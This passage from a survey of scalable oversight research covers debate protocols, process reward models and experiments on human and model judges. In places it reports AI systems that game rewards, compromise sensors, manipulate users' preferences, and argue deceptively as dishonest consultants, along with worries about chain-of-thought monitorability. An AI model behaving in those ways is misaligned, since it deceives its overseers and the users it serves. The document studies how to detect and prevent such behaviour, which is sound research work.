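The first theoretical reply starts with that complete written argument and reduces how much of it a person has to check. In their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent a task as a set of instructions $M$ that takes $T$ steps. Most steps are mechanical, but some call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. One debater, the proposer, defends the result, and the other, the critic, examines it.

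1. The proposer carries out the instructions and writes down every step, predicting what a person would say wherever human judgement is needed.
2. The critic repeats the work and names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the one step, asking a person if it involves human judgement.
4. If the step is correct, the proposer wins. If not, the critic wins.

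If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest critic finds it by carrying out the same instructions. If all the steps are correct, no objection can succeed. The protocol is therefore complete, meaning that an honest defender of a true claim can always win, and sound, meaning that an honest critic can always defeat a false one, even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power.

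This prevents obfuscation because the proposer can't rely on a large claim that nobody has worked out. In the prime number example, "there is no factor in this range" would not count as a step. The proposer would have to write out all the divisions, which would take far too long, or run the Miller-Rabin test, which would show that the number is not prime.

"Doubly efficient" refers to the honest debater and the judge. The 2018 theorem limited only the judge's work. In the new theorem, if a person's question has length $\ell$, the costs are

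$$\text{honest debater: } O(T\log T)\qquad \text{judge: } O(\ell\log T)\qquad \text{human judgements: } O(1)$$

The notation $O(\cdot)$ means "at most a constant multiple of", so the honest debater does little more work than the task requires. The number of human judgements does not depend on the task's length. The judge's work grows only with the logarithm of $T$, which doubles when a task goes from a thousand steps to a million.

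The theorem uses a form of cross-examination in which the judge can read selected parts of the record and question separate copies of the debaters. Without cross-examination, the debaters can still narrow the dispute by repeated halving, as in the prime-counting game, but the judge has to read a full snapshot of the computation's memory in each round.

The result also covers tasks in which the proposer must produce a solution, such as a research plan. The proposer first writes down the plan and its justification, and $M$ becomes the procedure for checking them. The time limit excludes the work of finding the plan.

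In training, a human rater answers only the judge's question, while the debaters rely on their own predictions of human answers. A developer could therefore train a model to draft contracts of any length by showing a rater only a few sentences from each. Once the model is in use, no person takes part, and users accept the proposer's output unless the critic objects. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this can be seen as a kind of process supervision, since the critic chooses a step of the work and the judge rules on it.

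### When human answers vary

The theorem as described so far assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The 2023 paper also covers answers that vary randomly, and its example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Suppose the proposer excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of raters would say it has a clear flaw. If the critic disputes the prediction, the judge asks many raters. The proposer wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters, and the critic wins otherwise.

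If the critic does not object, the debate continues with a random yes or no, drawn with the probability the proposer stated. Each debater contributes a random number to the draw, so neither can control the result. If nobody objects at any step, the last entry in the record becomes the verdict.

Small errors can accumulate over a long task. Suppose a plan is approved only if 100 judgements are all yes. If each has a 99.9% chance of being yes, the plan passes about 90% of the time, but at 99.4% it passes only 55% of the time. A proposer could misstate every probability by half a percentage point, and the judge would need a very large poll to notice the error at any one step.

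The theorem therefore requires the task to be insensitive to small changes in people's answers. Let $\mathcal O$ stand for human judgement and $\mathcal O'$ for any other source of answers. The task is $K$-Lipschitz if, for every input $x$,

$$\left|\Pr[M^{\mathcal O}(x)=1]-\Pr[M^{\mathcal O'}(x)=1]\right| < K\,\sup_z\left|\Pr[\mathcal O(z)=1]-\Pr[\mathcal O'(z)=1]\right|$$

The right-hand side is $K$ times the largest change in the probability of a yes to any single question $z$. Under this condition, an honest proposer with a true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a dishonest proposer with a false claim with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The debate needs $O(K^2)$ human judgements, which is fewer than checking every step only if $K$ is well below the square root of $T$. For the plan with 100 judgements, $K$ is at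 least 71, so the bound gives no reduction.

Even when $K$ is small, the constant is very large. The paper's protocol uses $192d^2\log 100$ samples to settle the disputed step, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up. With $K = 1$, that is about 20 million ratings. The proof only needs a number that does not grow with $T$, and a practical version could surely use fewer. The researchers also used the proof assistant Lean to check a version of the theorem with slightly different rules and constants.

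### What the reply leaves open

The guarantee applies only to work that the proposer can write out in full as steps a person could check. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues later described this as a significant sacrifice. A model that writes software would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. Researchers had originally hoped that debaters would expand only the part in dispute. Protocols from 2025 and 2026, including one by Li and colleagues, restore this approach for arguments that still hold if their parts contain small errors.

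The amount of work the honest debater must do also depends on the length of the version of the argument that people can check, which may be far longer than the model's own reasoning. A model might use a shortcut to reach a sound conclusion in a thousand steps, but the honest debater would have to work through the billions of steps needed to justify that shortcut to a person.

Some knowledge may have no step-by-step justification. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes gave the example of a rule of thumb that a model uses because it worked on all the training data. Checking the rule in a debate could mean going back through that data every time the rule came up. The slinky puzzle had raised the same difficulty on a small scale, because the debaters had good evidence for the answer but no explanation to give the judge.

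*How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper on verification with a single model, objects that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. The 2023 theorem does not require equal capability, since the honest side can beat a stronger opponent, but the honest side must be able to carry out all $T$ steps and predict human answers very accurately. The theorem does not establish whether training would produce such a model.

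Finally, the theorem allows for people whose answers vary but not for people who are consistently wrong. If most raters misread a statistical test in the same way, a proposer who predicts their mistake will win. In a later presentation of the work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed this bias and obfuscated arguments as problems for future research.

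## 2021 to 2023: rewarding steps instead of answers

In process supervision, the judge goes through the steps in order, without the critic used in doubly-efficient debate. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried this on mathematics, where a person can check each line and a program can check the final answer, so they could compare the two kinds of feedback on the same problems. Newer models have largely solved the benchmarks used in these experiments, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Later work on step scores still builds on the experiments and on the two reasons researchers gave for judging steps.

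### Accuracy and safety

One reason to reward steps is accuracy. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. A label on the outcome shows only that the solution failed, and a reward model needs many such failures to learn what they have in common. Labels on the steps show that the first six were right and the seventh was wrong. Researchers use the term credit assignment for tracing a result back to the steps that caused it. This is most difficult on hard problems, where nearly every solution a model writes contains a mistake and another "wrong" label adds little information.

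The other reason for rewarding steps is safety. Rewarding results also rewards whatever methods produced them, including ones nobody would approve of if they saw them. Rewarding steps that people understand and endorse reduces a system's incentive to find such methods. Either benefit could exist without the other. Step labels might make a model better at math without making it safer, and confining a system to steps its supervisors approve might make it safer but worse at its job.

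Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation building an AI research assistant, made the safety argument in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They credited most of the ideas to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. Developers of an outcome-based system optimise the whole system for a final result, while developers of a process-based system break the task into parts that people understand and supervise each part directly. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Similarly, someone deciding whether to take iron supplements can find relevant studies, discard the badly designed ones and combine the rest. A developer could train a model on human demonstrations of each step without waiting years to learn whether the supplements helped.

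This makes process supervision attractive for long-range forecasts and policy decisions, where results arrive too late to train on. Stuhlmüller and Byun were more worried about reward hacking when results are available, fearing that capable systems would eventually compromise sensors or corrupt institutions if that was the easiest route to a high score. Under process supervision, a person with AI tools would instead judge in advance whether a system's decisions looked sensible.

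*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives a milder example. An assistant trained on users' overall satisfaction might steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, an action can still change their preferences, but too late to affect its own reward, so training does not favour the action for that effect.

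Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to be tempted to return to training on outcomes. Training a whole system end to end nearly always improves its score on any one measure, but its parts then stop doing the separate jobs their designers gave them. They hoped process-based systems could protect themselves by rejecting changes that made them harder to understand. One reader replied that the people running such a system would have little reason to keep that rule.

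Ought's method also differs from the one used in the mathematics experiments. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) describes how Ought applied the method to questions about science. A developer split the task into sub-tasks, compared the results with reference answers, found the sub-task that had failed and refined it. In the mathematics experiments, a single network wrote the entire solution and the judges saw only its text. Uesato and colleagues warn that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network, and that the written steps need not represent it.

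### Scoring solutions by their answers

Experiments with rewarding individual steps grew out of a method that graded only the final answer. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. A GPT-3 model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers marked each solution right or wrong on that basis. They then trained another model, the verifier, to predict the mark. On a new problem, the verifier scored 100 solutions and returned the one it rated highest. Choosing the highest-rated solution this way is called best-of-N, and it helped about as much as making the model that wrote the solutions 30 times larger.

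Such a verifier is now called an outcome reward model, or ORM. Cobbe and colleagues noticed two weaknesses. The training data labelled solutions as correct even when they reached the right answer by faulty reasoning. For the smaller of their two models, results improved as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then declined, probably because of over-optimisation.

### DeepMind's comparison on school problems

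Uesato and colleagues used GSM8K to compare the two kinds of feedback on a 70-billion-parameter model. For the outcome-based version, they gave the model five worked examples and had it write 96 solutions to each training problem. They then trained it to imitate the solutions that ended in the right answer, and ran this cycle for up to five rounds. For the process-based version, they trained the model to imitate full solutions written by people.

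The researchers also trained two kinds of reward model to score the solutions. After each step, the outcome reward model (ORM) predicted whether the final answer would be right, and the process reward model (PRM) predicted whether all the steps so far were right. To label data for the PRM, human annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A mistake was major if the step contained false information or had to be undone to reach the right solution. Every step before the marked one counted as correct, and every later one as incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators, the researchers had 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

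They measured two error rates on the test problems. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators estimated reasoning error from 200 problems per model.

| What the solver learned from | How it chose among 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
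|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With a majority vote, the final-answer error of the two versions differed by about one percentage point, although the outcome-based version needed only a few tokens of human input per problem and the process-based version needed hundreds. In arithmetic, a wrong step usually produces a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers discourages most wrong steps. But when a wrong step still leads to the right answer, training on answers treats the solution as a success and makes such solutions more likely, and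 these are the solutions counted in the reasoning error metric.

In one problem, someone changes his face mask twice on each outing and goes out three times a day, and the task is to find how many masks he uses every two days. A model trained on answers correctly found six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12. Checking the answer could not penalise the false statement in the working.

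The ORM results were more surprising, because choosing solutions with an ORM cut reasoning error from 11.4% to 4.4% even though the ORM had learned only from final answers. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the network than solving the problem internally to check the answer. Such an ORM provides something close to process supervision, and training a solver on its scores, with no human solutions, reduced reasoning error to 5.5%. The researchers cautioned that this may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

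The reasoning figures are rough averages over two raters. The 12.4% in the table would be 2.1% if both raters had to see a mistake, and 22.8% if only one did. Raters agreed on 87% of whole solutions, but since most solutions were sound, much of that agreement would have occurred by chance. The figures are precise enough to distinguish roughly 12% from roughly 4%, but not to rank the methods that scored between 3.4% and 5.5%.

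Sound reasoning also seemed to make a model's mistakes easier to predict. When the researchers let a model decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, final-answer error fell about fivefold for the models that had imitated people, from 14.1% to 2.7% in the best case, but only threefold for the model trained on answers.

### OpenAI's 800,000 step labels

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model, harder problems and about 80 times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a collection well beyond school arithmetic. A version of GPT-4 without RLHF wrote the solutions after being trained to put each step on its own line.

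Human labelers then rated the steps. A positive step was correct, easy to verify and made progress. A neutral step was acceptable but made no progress, and labelers could also use this rating for ambiguous cases. All other steps were negative. For nearly all the data, labelers stopped at the first negative step. They could see the correct final answer but no worked solution, because one might have biased them towards a particular approach. Before the main phase, each labeler had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

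The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To avoid spending labellers' time on obvious blunders, the researchers mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these. As a result, only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer, although 73% of the steps were correct. In a simulation with smaller models, each label collected this way was about 2.6 times as useful as one from a randomly chosen solution. Human labelling is still expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it as hard to scale, so later researchers turned to machine-generated labels.

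### From step scores to a solution score

The PRM reads a solution and gives each step a probability of being right. To compare solutions, it needs one number for each, and Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

The product of the step probabilities estimates the probability that every step is right. It slightly penalises long solutions, since five steps at 0.98 each score 0.90 and twenty score 0.67. Using the lowest step probability instead made little difference, with 77.6% of problems solved compared with 78.2% for the product.

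An invented example shows how the two kinds of reward model treat a solution that is right by luck. A 64-litre tank contains 16 litres of water, and the question is what percentage of the tank is full.

| Step | Human label | PRM's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The full part is 16/64. | Positive | 0.98 |
| 2. Cross out the 6 in 16 and the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4. | Negative | 0.05 |
| 3. 1/4 is 0.25. | None (labelling has stopped) | 0.98 |
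| 4. 0.25 is 25%, so the tank is 25% full. | None | 0.98 |

Step 2 is wrong because crossing out matching digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, but the final answer is right. A developer training an ORM checks only the final answer, 25%, and labels this solution correct, just like one that divides 16 and 64 by 16. An ORM that predicted its labels perfectly would give both solutions a score of 1. The PRM gives the faulty solution 0.98 × 0.05 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.05. If the valid version of step 2 scores 0.97 and the other steps keep their scores, the sound solution gets 0.91.

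Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their test would have counted either tank solution as a success. The PRM could show an advantage only by picking more solutions with right answers, whether or not their reasoning was sound.

### The best of 1,860 solutions

The solver generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems. In the 2024 conference version, Lightman and colleagues report that the PRM's top choice was right for 78.2% of problems, the ORM's for 72.4%, and the most common answer for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew with the number of solutions. On the easiest problems, adding solutions slightly lowered the ORM's accuracy, because some were wrong but scored highly, while the PRM's accuracy stayed steady.

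The three methods ranked in the same order on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, published after the model's training data had been collected. Choosing among 100 solutions, the PRM got 72.9% right, the ORM 63.8% and the vote 61.3%. The ORM's small lead over the vote came from competition mathematics, since the vote did better on the calculus, chemistry and physics exams.

These comparisons are not quite fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. The ORM had roughly ten times as many, drawn at random, while the PRM had a smaller set selected to be instructive. The researchers therefore ran a controlled version with much smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labelers. They labelled identical solutions in three ways:

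- The large PRM marked the steps up to the first mistake.
- The large PRM marked the whole solution right only if it accepted every step.
- A program checked the final answer.

Reward models trained on the step labels did best at every dataset size, and those trained on answer checks did worst. The large PRM's whole-solution labels worked better than the answer checks because they mark solutions like the one about the tank as wrong. Its step labels worked better still, and they add only the location of the first mistake. This second comparison is the paper's best evidence for the accuracy argument, though the labels came from a model that was itself trained on step labels.

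Lightman and colleagues think the amount of feedback explains why DeepMind had found little difference in final answers. In their own data, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and a larger number did better. The harder problems may also have contributed to the different results.

Later results suggest that step labels have no inherent advantage over outcome labels. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, with training data that cover enough of the possible solutions, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to a factor polynomial in the number of steps. That factor can still be large. If it grew with the square of the number of steps, it would be 400 for a 20-step solution. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a small step checker that learned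 from outcome labels alone and beat all the trained PRMs in its comparison.

### Ranking answers without training the solver

Lightman and colleagues kept the solver fixed and chose to leave training it on the PRM's scores with reinforcement learning for later work. They use "supervision" to mean supervision of the reward model. Their result therefore shows that a PRM is good at choosing among solutions from a solver that was not trained on its scores. Choosing one of 1,860 solutions is a harder test than most (about 6.5 units of KL divergence), but reinforcement learning could also teach a solver to write steps that the PRM wrongly accepts.

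The researchers published some of these mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls in the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to have the same contents. The solution counted five favourable cases out of 30. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either. The PRM accepted the count, so training the solver on its scores would have rewarded similar mistakes.

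DeepMind trained a solver using scores from a process reward model (PRM). At each step of a solution, the solver proposed 96 continuations and the PRM picked the best. The solver then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. The gain was small: final-answer error fell to 12.9%, from 14.1% when the PRM was used only to choose among finished solutions, and reasoning error stayed about the same. The solver went through at most five rounds of imitation, so the experiment gives little evidence of how reliable a PRM would be in long reinforcement learning runs.

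### OpenAI's claim of safety at no cost

Making a system safer sometimes makes it perform worse. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and developers competing to release the most capable model may refuse to accept it. Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, since it was safer and more accurate. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) repeated the claim with the qualification "at least in the math domain" and said it was unknown how far the results would generalise.

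The experiments support the claim about performance, but only for choosing answers, and the comparison leaves out the cost of labelling. A program can check the answers to MATH problems at almost no cost, while people had to read 75,000 solutions to produce the step labels.

Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision has safety benefits because it directly rewards a chain of thought that people endorse and makes the reasoning easier to interpret. They did not measure deception, manipulation or tampering, and a model that solves textbook problems has little opportunity for any of them. The closest evidence is DeepMind's finding that feedback on steps reduced the number of right answers with wrong reasoning.

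Mathematics is also where safety measures should be expected to reduce performance least. Bad reasoning usually leads to bad answers there, so a developer who penalises it also gains accuracy. Uesato and colleagues point out that in other domains bad behaviour can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction. Forbidding manipulation would then lower the score. A negative alignment tax in mathematics is therefore weak evidence about the tax in such cases, which are the ones the safety argument is about.

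The labelers also had help that they would lack elsewhere. OpenAI's labelers could see the correct final answer, and DeepMind's had a full reference solution. Without these, a person would have to judge each step unaided. Uesato and colleagues note that process supervision generally requires more human understanding than outcome supervision. A developer can train a system to lay out computer chips by measuring power use and area, but judging each design decision takes an expert. The researchers suggest that debate or amplification might help supply that understanding.

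In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (2023), Steven Byrnes accepts that the tax may be zero or negative for current systems but expects it to become very large for much more capable ones. He was discussing Holden Karnofsky's version, in which a supervisor judges proposed actions before anyone carries them out. If an AI designing an aircraft proposes asking the bolt supplier at what temperature it tempers its steel, a supervisor who has not followed the whole project cannot tell whether the question is important or pointless. Unless the supervisor can tell, the AI gains nothing from asking an important question. The supervisor might also reject a brilliant move whose merits no human could see, as Go experts might have done with some of AlphaGo's moves. Byrnes had in mind a design unlike today's language models and says his conclusions may not carry over to them.

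He also objects that the name "process-based" can mislead. Each written step is the outcome of computation that nobody has inspected, so approving the step does not mean approving that computation. A model rewarded for steps that look right might learn to write such steps whatever it is computing. This worry later changed how developers treated the chain of thought. By 2026, OpenAI regarded having graded the chain of thought during reinforcement learning as an accident and investigated whether the grading had made its models harder to monitor. It concluded that any effect was probably small, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

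## 2022 to 2024: the first tests of debate with people and language models

OpenAI had published no win rates for its physics debates, so in 2022 it was still unclear whether debate helps a human judge. Over the next three years, researchers at New York University, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere measured how often judges reached the right answer with and without debate. Most used the same set of reading comprehension questions. The language models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores may not apply to current models.

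### A story that only the debaters can read

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) introduced a collection of multiple-choice questions about English passages that average about 5,000 tokens. The question writers had read the whole passage. Readers in a hurry could answer only about half of the questions, while readers with enough time got 93.5% right.

Debate researchers mostly chose the hardest questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the passage but everyone got right with unlimited time. They reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Many of the passages are old science fiction stories, so a judge can't work out the answer from general knowledge.

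In what became the standard design, two debaters read the story and each defends one of the options. The judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote. Software checks each quotation against the text, so the judge can trust that it is accurate, but not that the debater has interpreted it fairly. Researchers call this difference in access to the story information asymmetry. It gives the debaters more expertise than the judge without requiring them to be cleverer. The researchers can then grade the judge's decision against a known answer.

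### Arguments that did not help

In the earliest experiments, judges could briefly read the passage they were asked about. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 14 professional writers wrote arguments of up to 500 characters for right and wrong options, each with one to three supporting extracts. They earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their option. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question. Some saw only the passage, some also saw the extracts for both options, and some saw the arguments as well.

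Extracts improved the judges' accuracy, but adding arguments did not. About half of the questions had a wrong option that both attracted hurried readers and seemed the most plausible mistake to careful ones. On these questions, judges scored 68.0% with the passage alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments. Nearly a quarter of the workers who answered a later survey had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the format might be why the arguments didn't help, since the two writers had worked independently, without answering each other.

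*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether adding a rebuttal to each argument helped judges choose the right answer. New writers wrote the rebuttals, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per decision. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The right answer was to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one was to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line about the masters' displeasure and said that such masters were probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that something is absent from a story, so a judge has to infer it from the other side's failure to produce an example.

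Judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly with extracts alone and 72.2% after also reading the arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they answered wrongly about 13% of the time with or without arguments. The experiment had too few judges to rule out a small benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

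### Human debaters and the consultancy baseline

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clearly positive result with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They made several changes at once. The judge could no longer see the story, most of the debaters came from New York University's debating team, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to stop. In each round a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quotations.

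Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy, the comparison that most later studies use. One expert, the consultant, argues for an answer unopposed. The researchers assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise, and the judge doesn't know which. The consultant gets twice as much space as a single debater, so the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. Michael and colleagues intended this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model may be trying to mislead the person rating it.

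Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, at 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4.0. The scoring rule shows how badly some consultancies went. A judge's score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped at once would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so the average consultancy judge would have scored better by refusing to listen. Confident mistakes are expensive under this rule, and dishonest consultants deceived judges 40% of the time.

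The 10-point difference in accuracy is only modest evidence on its own (p = 0.04). The researchers added consultancy four months after they began collecting debates, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. But their analysis of the mistakes supports the result. In 52% of the consultancies that misled the judge, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal a key piece of evidence, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted.

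When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and rarely addressed its opponent's points. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Consultancy looked good here because GPT-4 was bad at deception, and developers can't count on that as models improve.

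### A consultant who lies half the time

Forcing the consultant to defend a wrong answer in half the cases makes the baseline easier to beat. If $c$ is the share of cases in which the consultant defends the right answer, $h$ the share of honest consultants the judge believes, and $d$ the share of dishonest ones the judge believes, then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,h + (1-c)(1-d)$$

In the human consultancies, $c$ was about 0.5 and $d$ was 0.4, so an accuracy of 74% implies that $h$ was about 0.88. If the consultants had chosen their own answers and been right nine times out of ten, the same $h$ and $d$ would have given an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.6, or about 85%, slightly better than debate. This estimate is probably too high, because the consultants would tend to get harder questions wrong, and judges might be easier to mislead on those.

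In March 2024, Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as a fairer comparison with debate. Bowman and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment, in which people chatted with an unreliable assistant. The original version of consultancy, which assigns the consultant the correct answer half the time, can be defended on the grounds that it was never meant as a practical method. The even split gives the judge the same starting odds as in a debate, so any difference in accuracy comes from the format. It also tests how the judge responds when the model is wrong, which matters most if the judge's verdicts will be used to train the model.

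### More persuasive models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger debaters to revisit GPT-4's failure. The debaters were GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling, in which another copy of the model stood in for the judge and picked the most convincing of 16 versions of each argument. Debates ran for three rounds. The researchers tested model judges and 21 selected human judges, who made 953 judgements on 47 questions in the final test.

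| Experts | Judge | Debate | Consultancy | Judge without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 (Khan and colleagues) | Model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

The two studies used different questions, so their rows are only roughly comparable. In the newer study, both kinds of judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

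Khan and colleagues also tested how debaters' skill at winning affects judges' accuracy. They made 20 debaters from four models, using different amounts of selection for persuasiveness, and ran a tournament to give each an Elo rating. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself in front of a judge. Judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters, because selecting for persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. With consultants, the same selection made judges less accurate.

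This result was the most encouraging of the period, because choosing arguments by how well they persuade a judge doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But best-of-16 selection optimizes only weakly compared with training, and all the models had already been trained with RLHF, which tends to make them honest. The researchers did not know whether debate would work with models inclined to deceive.

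### Nine tasks and weaker judges

A reading test that hides the story from the judge is an unusual case of a judge knowing less than the debaters. A person supervising a stronger model may have all the same documents and still not follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested debate on nine tasks. Three hid an article from the judge. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and one used questions with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

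Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues warned that consultancy was probably a low bar, because the consultant had a 50% chance of defending a wrong answer. They added a stricter test that compared debate with letting the judge answer alone.

On the tasks with a hidden article, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than without help. All of them, including judges weaker than the debaters, did better still when they could read the article themselves.

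On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. It made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate (p = 0.037), made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. The results for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters.

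Kenton and colleagues thought the comparison might be unfair to debate because developers train and select models to answer questions directly, and judging an argument between two other models is a much less familiar task. Training judges on debates might therefore close the gap.

They also tested open consultancy and added open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chooses and the other opposes it. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions in the hidden-article tasks, 84% in the other text tasks and 71% in the image task. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they rejected wrong choices much more often but accepted right ones somewhat less often. Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy than open debate on the hidden-article tasks.

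Which format is better depends on the purpose. Consider a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 88% of the time. In the formula above, $h$ and $d$ are both 1, so the judge's accuracy is 88%. But the judge's verdicts can't be used to train the model, because right and wrong answers receive the same reward. Suppose instead that, after a debate, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. Accuracy falls to about 81%, but right answers are now rewarded more often than wrong ones. Debate is therefore better for correcting the model's mistakes, although a developer who only wants the best available answer should prefer the judge who always agrees.

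Stronger debaters made judges more accurate here too, but the effect was smaller than Khan and colleagues had found and was clearest when judges could not see the article. Adding debate rounds or choosing the best of four arguments made no significant difference. In 2025 and 2026, researchers returned to judges who can see everything, using much stronger models.

### The first training runs

In all the model experiments so far, developers had told the models to debate but had not trained them to win. Anthropic tried training in 2023. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, describes reinforcement learning with Claude 2 on QuALITY questions with the story hidden from the judge. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had struggled with models that ignored their opponents, so each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. The judge was also a model. If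 $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the scores (logits) from which it computes the probabilities of the two answers, the debaters' rewards were

$$r_A = \ell_A - \ell_B, \qquad r_B = \ell_B - \ell_A$$

Each debater's reward is the logarithm of the odds the judge gives its answer. If the judge gives answer A four times the probability of answer B, debater A receives log 4, or about 1.39, and debater B loses the same amount. In the first runs, the reward also included a score from a general preference model, which later proved unnecessary.

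Training made the debaters more convincing. The judge trained alongside them, learning from the correct answers. Its accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps. A judge that saw only the question and the two options stayed at about 67%, well above chance, so the options themselves contained some hints.

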